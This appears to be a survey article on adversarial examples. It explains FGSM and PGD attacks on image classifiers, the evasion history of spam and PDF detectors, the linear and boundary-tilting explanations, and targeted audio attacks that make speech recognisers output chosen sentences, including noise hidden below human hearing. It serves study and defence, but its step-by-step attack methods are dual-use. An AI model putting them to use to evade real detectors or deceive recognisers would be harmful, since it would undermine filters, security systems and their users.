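# Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks, in Digital Data and in Physical Objects

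## Classifiers, small changes and how an attack is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. In a typical example from MIT lecture notes, an image classifier labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner after someone adds noise too faint for the eye to notice.

In symbols, let x be the original input, y its true class and f(x) the class that the model predicts. A change δ, the perturbation, turns x into an adversarial example x + δ if

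‖δ‖ ≤ ε  and  f(x + δ) ≠ y.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of a change, and ε is the budget, the largest perturbation the attacker may use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that both are part of the definition, since a model can be robust under one norm and budget and fragile under another. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that some papers count any x + δ whose predicted label differs from that of x, while many also require that the model classify the unaltered x correctly.

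### From picture to prediction

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, making 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. The classifier receives only this list of values, which is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

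A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds offsets and applies a simple non-linear function. The weights and offsets are the model's parameters. The final output is one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "frog" become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the prediction is "cat".

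The loss measures how wrong this output is. A common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the true class. For this output, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a frog. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the picture to raise it.

The gradient supplies the direction. With respect to the input, it is a list of 3,072 slopes, one per value, and *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains each slope as the local rate of change when all the other values stay put. A positive slope means that raising the value raises the loss, a negative slope that lowering it does. For small changes the effects simply add:

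loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker's best choice under this approximation is to change every value by the full ε, up where its slope is positive and down where it is negative. This raises the loss by about ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + …). With slopes of 0.5, −2 and 0.1 and an ε of 0.1, the attacker adds (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1) and raises the loss by about 0.26. Random noise of the same strength raises the loss far less, because some of its changes raise the loss while others lower it, and these effects mostly cancel. The approximation holds only close to x, so stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one and bring the picture back within the ε limit whenever it goes outside.

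### Measuring the change

Three norms dominate the literature. Take an "image" of only three values and the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0).

- L∞ is the largest change to any one value: 0.04.
- L2 is the straight-line length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- L0 is the number of values changed: 2.

The perturbation (0.05, 0, 0) has the same L2 length but an L0 of 1. On a real picture, the choice of norm affects how the change looks. An L∞ budget allows a faint change everywhere, whereas an L0 budget allows a few pixels to change completely. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, calculate L0 by counting each pixel once if any of its three colour values differs.

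The most common budget for images is an L∞ of 8/255. A pixel with a red value of 120 may then take any value from 112 to 128, and every other color value in the image may also change by up to 8. On the scale from 0 to 1 this is 0.031, about 3 percent of the range. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by the full amount, the change has an L2 length of 1.74, compared with 1 for switching a single value from fully off to fully on.

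The figure of 8/255 is best taken as a convention that makes results comparable, not as the point where people start to notice a change. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS score of 0.067 for its 8/255 perturbations, where higher scores mean that two images look less alike. Saving the same image again as a near-lossless JPEG scored 0.006, and trimming two pixels and resizing scored 0.074. The perturbations were perceptible on close inspection in a minority of images. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts looked at physical examples and by majority vote put the limit of visibility at 16/255. In their most extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, err by changing only the lowest-order bit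 of each pixel, a step of 1/255.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. If the attacker wants the pig classified as an airliner, for example, "tractor" doesn't count. Some targets are easier to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner reported separate results for the easiest wrong class, a random one and the hardest. In a universal attack, the attacker computes one perturbation and adds it unchanged to many different inputs, hoping to fool the model on most of them.

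Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, which may be probabilities or only a label. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, caution against taking "black box" to mean total ignorance, because such an attacker still knows what task the system performs and, for images, that its inputs are pixels.

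That is often enough to find or train a surrogate model, compute the perturbation on that model and try it on the real target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer. Carlini and colleagues write that an example made for one model will often fool another, even if the second has a different architecture and different training data.

They nevertheless recommend that defenders test against white-box attackers, even when the parameters will stay secret. They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key. A model that is robust to white-box attacks is also robust to black-box attacks, but the reverse is not always true.

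### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for defended models, defines robust accuracy as the share on which the prediction stays correct under every permitted perturbation. There are too many perturbations to test one by one. At 8/255, a colour value has up to 17 settings, which gives a single CIFAR-10 image about 17³⁰⁷², or 10³⁷⁸⁰, permitted variants. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that exact checking is computationally intractable in general. Random sampling can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure.

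Researchers measure robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the test images that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and the attack finds adversarial examples for 4,000 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 50 percent. The 4,000 failures are certain, but a better attack may also succeed on some of the remaining 5,000 images, so 50 percent is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. When researchers run several attacks, they should count an image as robust only if it withstands all of them.

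The bound can be far from the true value. Defensive distillation, a defence in which a second network learns from the softened probabilities of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks that succeeded on every image. A common reason for such failures is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the model's gradient useless for finding adversarial examples, but the examples still exist and an attacker can find them by other methods.

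Certified methods instead give a lower bound on a model's robustness, by proving mathematically that no adversarial example exists within the budget for a given share of the test images. *RobustBench* omits such bounds because they often fall far below the model's actual robustness. The proofs also cover only the images examined, so they don't guarantee robustness on other images.

Another way to score an attack, without fixing a budget, is to find the smallest perturbation that changes each prediction and average its size over many images. Biggio and Roli accept that this measures sensitivity but think it is a poor test of security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change and would rather use the largest perturbation allowed to make the error as confident as possible. They recommend plotting accuracy as the budget increases.

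### When the change is plain to see

Norms match human perception poorly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many of its values, some by a lot, but the picture looks the same. A printed patch stuck on an object, by contrast, is visible to everyone. Its colours may be as strong as the printer allows, and no small ε describes it, but people still recognise the object. For physical attacks of this sort, "small" has to mean that the alteration does not change people's judgement of the object.

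In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) went further and dropped the requirement that the change be small. They counted any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err as adversarial, and they considered what real attackers need. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright detector, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a thick border as long as they can enjoy the fight. A malware writer needs the program to keep working and may not care what it looks like. Gilmer and colleagues criticised most papers on defence for invoking security but studying an attacker limited to tiny perturbations, without identifying anyone who faces that limit.

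Carlini and colleagues, whose paper shares an author (Ian Goodfellow) with that critique, concede that the norm-based setting is highly limited. They defend it because it is exact enough to test, and because a model that fails against tiny perturbations will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. This argument seems right, but it supports only the claim that robustness within a norm is necessary for security, and doesn't show how far it is from being sufficient.

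*SCOOTER* (2025) replaces the norm in the definition with human judgement. Human annotators must give the altered image the same label as the original and must not perceive it as modified. A visible patch would meet the first condition but not the second, so even definitions based on human judgement differ in what they include.

### From spam filters to deep networks

The practice is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) started from spammers who were defeating a type of email filter called naive Bayes. Such a filter gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Spammers inserted innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation. The paper described this as a game in which the spammer looks for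 the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total under the threshold. This is the search for the smallest δ, except that the size of a change is measured by its cost to the spammer instead of by a norm.

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes tests, presented in 2004, in which only 0.04 percent of spam padded with random words got through the filter. But by sending 10,000 messages and tracking which ones arrived, Graham-Cumming found a short list of words that worked. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) tests attacks on filters built from labelled Hotmail messages. Adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam past the filter, and 30 were enough if the attacker could send the filter test queries.

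These filters were linear, so a word carried the same weight in every message, and an attacker who learned the weights knew what to change. Some researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be safer. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files and got only 0.025 percent of the files past it. The rate was low because the attack was weak. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, online since 2017), by Biggio, Corona and colleagues including Šrndić and Laskov, describes an attack that follows the gradient of the classifier's score. The attack only added keywords to a PDF, since removing any might corrupt the file. Five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past a linear detector, and a non-linear one took somewhat more. The attack worked almost as well when the researchers had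 no access to the detector and used a surrogate trained on 100 files.

Neural networks appeared to resist the attack until Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew each malicious file towards typical legitimate ones. Without that term, the attack had no slope to follow for most malicious files, because the network's score was almost flat there. The same paper also shows a handwritten "3" that a linear classifier took for a "7", although it only weakly resembled one.

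Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) came across adversarial examples while studying what deep networks learn from images, and reported them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected that changing a prediction would take visible alterations to the object or its background. Hardly perceptible changes were enough, and the same changes could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data.

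## The panda classified as a gibbon

Szegedy and colleagues turned the search for an adversarial example into an optimisation problem. Given an image x with values between 0 and 1, and a wrong class l of their own choosing, they looked for the change r that would

minimise ‖r‖₂  subject to  f(x + r) = l,

with every value of x + r still between 0 and 1. This is hard to solve exactly, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a sum instead:

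c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is low when the network assigns a high probability to the target class l, and the constant c sets the weight given to the size of the change. The team minimised this objective with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, and searched over c for a small change that still made the network classify the image as l.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for adversarial examples on several small networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in grey images of 28 × 28 pixels. The search also covered AlexNet, a 2012 classifier for the large photograph collection ImageNet, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. It found an adversarial example barely distinguishable from the original for every image tested. The paper shows a random selection of altered photographs that AlexNet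 all labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in a colour value. Random noise did far less damage. On MNIST, a network still classified 51 percent of the digits correctly after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable, whereas adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

To find out whether the examples depended on one particular network, the team split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They made adversarial examples for one network and tested two other networks on them. The table gives those two networks' error rates.

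| Network tested | Smallest change that fooled the original network (about 0.06) | Same change enlarged to 0.1 | Random noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different layer sizes, same half of the data | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same layer sizes, other half of the data | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

When the changes were smallest, few examples fooled the network trained on different images. This is unsurprising because the search finds a change just large enough to fool the original network, and that change will fail on a second network whose boundary is only slightly further away. Enlarging the changes made the transfer between networks unmistakable, and a quirk of one network could not easily explain it.

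The team had only a tentative explanation. Adversarial examples might occupy "pockets" of the input space so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely spread that one lies near every image, as rational numbers lie near every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated this with a rule for telling positive numbers from negative ones that is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the rule passes any test on such numbers, although errors lie arbitrarily close to every number. They then asked why a network would learn such a strange rule.

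### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the trouble with neural networks was that they were too linear, and that no intricate pockets were needed. If so, an attacker should not need a search either. Where the linear approximation of the loss holds, the best perturbation within an L∞ budget changes every value by the full ε, up or down according to its slope:

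δ = ε · sign(g),

where g is the gradient at x. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs the gradient only once, and the routine that computes gradients during training, backpropagation, supplies it at about the cost of one training step on that image. The choice of norm determines the form of the answer. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation points along the gradient itself, so values with steep slopes change more than values with shallow ones.

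GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence, according to KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019). After one FGSM step with an ε of 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 is about the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The researchers changed the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, and KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* describes the change as too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. An attacker who had to submit an ordinary image file would need a somewhat larger change.

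On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25. A softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers, got 99.9 percent of the test digits wrong, with average confidence of 79.3 percent in its wrong answers. A deeper "maxout" network got 89.4 percent wrong, with average confidence of 97.6 percent. These error rates are striking for a single step, but an ε of 0.25 is 64 of the 255 grey levels, a change anyone can see. The researchers defended the choice by arguing that an MNIST pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and people can read the altered digits without difficulty. The MNIST results show that the networks make errors people don't, but the evidence that invisible changes can cause errors comes from photographs.

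### Many small steps

FGSM follows the slope at x all the way to the edge of the budget, although the slope may change on the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeated the step many times, changing each colour value by only 1 on the scale from 0 to 255 and recomputing the gradient each time. They called this the basic iterative method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point near the image and used the name projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L∞ budget, it works as follows:

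1. Choose a random starting image in which every value lies within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Raise each value by a small step α if its slope is positive, and lower it by α if its slope is negative.
4. Project: move any value that now differs from the original by more than ε back to the nearest permitted value, and keep all values within the normal range for an image.
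5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If the model still gives the right answer, start again from another random point.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ)),

where gₜ is the gradient at the current image xₜ, and Π stands for the projection. Suppose a colour value is 120 in the original, ε is 8, α is 2 and the random start puts it at 123. If its slope stays positive, it goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection returns to 128. The attack climbs the loss, so the word "descent" fits only if one thinks of it as descending on minus the loss.

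The extra steps make the attack stronger. Kurakin and colleagues attacked the classifier Inception v3 on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. FGSM roughly halved its accuracy at an ε of 2 out of 255, the smallest they tried, but raising ε to as much as 32 hardly lowered it further. The iterative method did more damage at every ε below 48. Mądry and colleagues used an ε of 8 to attack a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks. It classified 87.3 percent of the unaltered images correctly, 56.1 percent after FGSM, 50.0 percent after seven PGD steps and 45.8 percent after twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

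Since PGD can end on a local peak of the loss and miss a higher one, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that an isolated higher peak could still exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

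### Why tiny changes add up

The linear explanation needs nothing more than a long sum. Take a classifier that multiplies each of 3,072 inputs by a weight of +0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the results to get a logit. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 wants to lower that logit, and so lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. All the contributions then point the same way:

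3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93

If the attacker picks the directions at random, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only

√3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 0.035.

The aligned change shifts the logit √3,072, or about 55, times as much as a typical random change. In a two-class model that converts the logit z to a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the aligned change lowers a logit of 1 to −0.93 and the probability from 73 percent to 28 percent. A typical random change moves the probability by less than one percentage point. Both changes alter each input by at most about 3 percent of its range.

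Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the aligned shift as εmn, for n inputs with an average weight size of m, and concluded that a linear model with enough inputs must have adversarial examples. They extended this to deep networks because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

In the formula, the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, which overstates the growth. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that typical weights get smaller as the number of inputs grows. Training normally starts with random weights of a typical size of 1/√n for n inputs, to keep the signal at a constant strength from layer to layer. For 3,072 inputs this is 0.018, close to the 0.02 in the example. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many. The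 attacker's shift would be 49 times as large if the weights stayed the same size, but because they shrink, it is only 7 times as large.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the vulnerability grows with √n in untrained networks of almost all the then common architectures. In their experiments, this growth persisted after training but weakened under strong regularisation, which uses penalties to keep a model's response simple or smooth. The damage from actual attacks also came close to what the gradient alone predicted. The researchers attribute the vulnerability to the classifiers rather than the images, since a sharper photograph ought to be easier to recognise.

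### Where the straight line holds

The success of FGSM is good evidence for the linear explanation, because a single step would be unlikely to work so often if the loss surface were jagged. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved one MNIST digit steadily along its FGSM direction and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network. The logits followed nearly straight lines, and the network misclassified the digit over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples in this test filled broad, connected regions, which is evidence against the idea that they lie in tiny pockets.

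Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a very different model, a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. FGSM still gave it an error rate of 55.4 percent on MNIST, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2 percent. Linearity could also help explain why the same adversarial example fools several models, if different networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, the team gave adversarial examples made for the maxout network to the linear softmax classifier and the RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. For the RBF and maxout networks, the figure was 54.3 percent. The team conceded that their hypothesis does not account for all the shared mistakes.

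The linear approximation breaks down as ε grows. On Inception v3, raising ε from 2 to 32 barely helped FGSM, although a linear loss would have kept rising. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that point partly against the gradient at the original image. Under the linear approximation these should lower the loss, so the attack must have followed a curved path to reach them. They also found that training on FGSM examples with a large ε gave a network no robustness to PGD. They reported that for small ε, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD.

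### Linear classifiers that resist

Tanay and Griffin criticized the core of the argument, its account of linear classifiers. They wrote that the attacker's shift does grow with the number of inputs, but so does the score that the unaltered image produces, and only the ratio between the two matters. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then enlarged the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained it again. Making the model misclassify 99 percent of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the classifier was no easier to fool with fifty times as many inputs.

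This is consistent with the growth with √n because the two results concern different weights. The SVM's weights formed a smooth pattern that resembled the average 3 minus the average 7, so the contributions of an ordinary digit's pixels add up systematically, as those of the attacker's changes do. With random weights, an ordinary image's contributions largely cancel while the attacker's do not, so the attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs. The number of inputs therefore matters less than how well the weights match the ways real images differ.

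Tanay and Griffin constructed an artificial example in which a linear model with 10,000 inputs has no adversarial examples. They generated images of 100 × 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. To push an image from the black class to the boundary, an attacker has to turn its right half grey, and a person would then also call it halfway between the classes.

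Tanay and Griffin also disputed how far the MNIST results apply to deep networks. Fooling a linear model on digits takes a clearly visible change. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen nothing in that change that resembled 3s and 7s, whereas Tanay and Griffin saw it as the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The perturbations that fool GoogLeNet, by contrast, are faint and look like noise.

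### Tilting the boundary

Their alternative starts from the observation that natural images occupy only a thin region, often called the data manifold, of the space of all possible inputs. Training determines where the boundary between two classes crosses that region but does little to constrain the angle at which it crosses.

A two-dimensional example shows the consequence. Suppose cats lie near the point (−1, 0) and dogs near (1, 0), and the second coordinate is almost always zero and means nothing to a person. The boundary x₁ = 0 separates them, and a cat at (−1, 0) is a distance of 1 from it. The boundary x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 separates them equally well when x₂ is zero, but the same cat crosses it if its second coordinate rises above 0.1. This boundary is tilted so that it lies close to every cat and dog, along a direction in which the data hardly vary. In thousands of dimensions, a random change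 is unlikely to point in that one direction, so random noise rarely changes the classification.

Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt against a simple reference classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average. Its boundary crosses the line between the two averages at its midpoint and at a right angle. For any other linear classifier whose boundary passes close to the midpoint, the strength of its adversarial examples equals the angle between its weights and those of the reference. In the two-dimensional example, this angle is 84 degrees. They also calculated that a tilt can have little effect on ordinary accuracy. If the data follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the second direction changes the label of only 0.2 percent of the data.

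Fitting every training image can make a classifier tilt. Tanay and Griffin returned to the half-black and half-white images and replaced 5 percent of them with pure noise, which made 2.5 percent the lowest possible error rate on new images. An SVM that was allowed some training errors stayed within 3 degrees of the reference, and its adversarial examples were very weak. When they forced the SVM to classify every training image correctly, it used faint accidental differences among the noise images and tilted by 87 degrees. Barely perceptible, noise-like changes now fooled it, much like those that fool GoogLeNet. For the 3s and 7s, gradually weakening the regularisation increased the angle from 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at an intermediate angle, and tilting further only produced overfitting, a closer fit to the training images at the expense of new ones.

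Tanay and Griffin conjectured from the resemblance to GoogLeNet's perturbations that deep networks suffer from a curved version of the same overfitting. Their own results support the geometric explanation better than the link to overfitting. When they rescaled the digits so that every pixel had the same variance, the SVM became slightly more accurate on test images, but its angle was 86 degrees. A second rescaling, which equalised the variance along every direction in the data, gave an angle of about 90 degrees and a test error of 1.5 percent, and changes of the order of 10⁻¹⁸ could fool the model. A boundary can therefore tilt severely without the loss of test accuracy that normally reveals overfitting. Regularising the weights did not prevent the tilt, because the penalty applied to the rescaled values and no longer reflected distances between pixels. Deep networks also transform their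 inputs, and Tanay and Griffin admitted that they did not know how to regularise these networks effectively.

Transfer is also hard for the conjecture to explain. Goodfellow and colleagues had already objected that overfitting does not explain why different models make the same mistakes. They averaged the outputs of twelve maxout networks, and FGSM still produced an error rate of 91.1 percent. But the twelve networks were trained on the same images, so they might have learned the same accidental patterns. Szegedy and colleagues found stronger evidence when they split MNIST between two networks, which then had no training images in common. Tilting could still explain that result if both halves of the data led the networks to rely on the same low-variance directions, but those directions would then have to reflect some regularity in the data and not just accidents of one sample.

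*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) applies the tilting account to networks trained on adversarial examples, and conjectures that this training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. Such networks have gradients that look more like recognisable image content, and their adversarial examples lie closer to the data manifold. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still calls the origins of adversarial examples mysterious, and lists local linearity and boundary tilting among several competing explanations.

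## A recording transcribed as another sentence, and attacks on text and program files

An image classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, whereas a speech recogniser can output any sentence. An attacker who wants a particular sentence has to control the output letter by letter. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) added faint noise to recordings and made Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser, transcribe them as sentences they had chosen. They concentrated on targeted attacks because an untargeted one might only turn "sentence" into "sentense", which is of little use.

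### From sound to letters

A digital recording is a list of numbers that trace the height of the sound wave. DeepSpeech receives 16,000 of them per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. It first divides the recording into 50 frames per second and measures how strong the different pitches are in each frame. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one frame to the next, then gives each frame a probability for every letter from a to z, for the space, and for a blank symbol that stands for no character.

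The recogniser turns frames into text by merging neighbouring repeats of a symbol and then deleting the blanks. If a dash stands for the blank, the six frames a a b – – b become "abb". The blank allows double letters, since two b's in a row would otherwise merge into one.

Many sequences of frames, called alignments, lead to the same text. The probability of an alignment is the product of its frames' probabilities, and the probability of a text is the sum over all its alignments. Take a recording of two frames and an alphabet of two letters:

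| | a | b | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Frame 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Three alignments give the text "a": a a, a – and – a. Their probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.15 add up to 0.63. Only one alignment gives "ab", with a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is minus the natural logarithm of a text's total probability, so it is 0.46 for "a" and 2.12 for "ab".

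The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* explains that this construction is used because speech is a continuous wave, and it is hard to tell where one word ends and the next begins. With the CTC loss, those boundaries don't have to be marked in the training data. The loss also helps an attacker, who can lower it for a false transcript without deciding in advance which letter belongs to which moment.

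### Changing the transcript

For a recording x and a target sentence t, Carlini and Wagner looked for a perturbation δ that would

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, t)  subject to  dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ.

This resembles the sum that Szegedy and colleagues minimised for images, and c again sets the balance between keeping the change small and making it succeed. The gradient passes back through the network and the first processing step to every number in the recording. Whenever a perturbation worked, the researchers lowered the loudness limit τ and continued searching, until they could find no quieter one that worked.

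They measured loudness in decibels, relative to the recording:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(largest value in δ) − 20 · log₁₀(largest value in x),

ignoring signs. This is the L∞ norm on a logarithmic scale. If the recording peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 1,000, the distortion is −20 dB, and every further 20 dB makes the perturbation ten times smaller.

The test used 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's speech collection, with ten false transcripts for each. A single wrong character counted as failure. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, with a mean distortion of −31 dB, which is roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Ninety-five percent of the distortions were between −15 and −45 dB. One attack took about an hour on a single graphics card.

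The CTC loss keeps rewarding changes to letters that already match the target, which makes the perturbation larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore took the alignment from a first successful attack and switched to a loss that ignores a frame once its target symbol is the most probable one. They also gave each frame its own weight, so that one difficult letter would not make the whole recording noisier. These changes lowered the mean distortion to −38 dB. The quieter examples were reliable only against greedy decoding, which takes the most probable symbol in every frame. With beam search, which compares many alignments, the transcription was often close to the target sentence but did not match it.

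| Result | Mean distortion | Peak of the perturbation, relative to the recording's |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen sentence | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Chosen sentence, improved loss, greedy decoding | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Classical music transcribed as a sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech transcribed as nothing | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The recogniser outputs at most one character per frame, which limits it to 50 characters per second. The attack reached this limit, so a short clip can be transcribed as a long text, but the perturbation was much louder. Making the recogniser ignore speech was the easiest task, which helps to explain why long recordings were easier to redirect than short ones. The attacker can make the recogniser ignore the sounds that don't fit the target and build the target from those that do.

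FGSM, the single gradient step that works well on images, could make DeepSpeech err but could not make it produce a chosen sentence. Along the FGSM direction, the loss fell steeply at first and then levelled off far above the value needed. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the recogniser is too non-linear for the linear explanation to hold. The comparison with images is not quite fair, since producing a whole chosen sentence is much harder than causing an image to be assigned any wrong class. Still, their experiment shows that local linearity does not fully explain targeted attacks on speech.

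The examples were also fragile. A little random noise stopped them from working. Making them resistant to noise raised the distortion by about 10 dB, and making them resistant to MP3 compression raised it by about 15 dB. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that their examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. The Gradient added that voice-controlled systems can ask for confirmation before they act, which makes such attacks less dangerous than attacks on the vision of a self-driving car.

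### Noise that listeners miss

A change with a low decibel figure can still be audible. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, point out that the ear responds to the energy of a sound and not to the size of single values, and that speech can completely hide a fairly large perturbation. In this effect, called masking, a loud tone makes quieter tones of similar pitch inaudible. MP3 compression uses this effect to save space. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used the same kind of hearing thresholds to shape adversarial noise against a recogniser that was only partly a neural network.

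Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied masking to Lingvo, a fully neural recogniser. For overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second, they calculated the masking threshold, which is the loudest sound at each pitch that the original speech would cover. The first stage of the attack found a small perturbation that produced the target sentence. The second stage dropped the size limit and instead penalised any part of the perturbation above the masking threshold. The penalty increased while the perturbation still produced the target sentence and decreased when it did not.

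Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings exactly as the attackers wanted, although it got only 58.6 percent of the unaltered sentences completely right. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online to listen with headphones. When asked whether a single clip contained any background noise, they said yes for 19 percent of the original clips, 23 percent of the masked examples and 66 percent of the examples made by Carlini and Wagner's method. The difference between 19 and 23 percent was not statistically significant.

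In a stricter test, listeners heard the original and the masked version together and picked the original as more natural 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The masked noise was therefore faintly audible to someone who heard both versions, but a victim would normally hear only one.

### Through a loudspeaker

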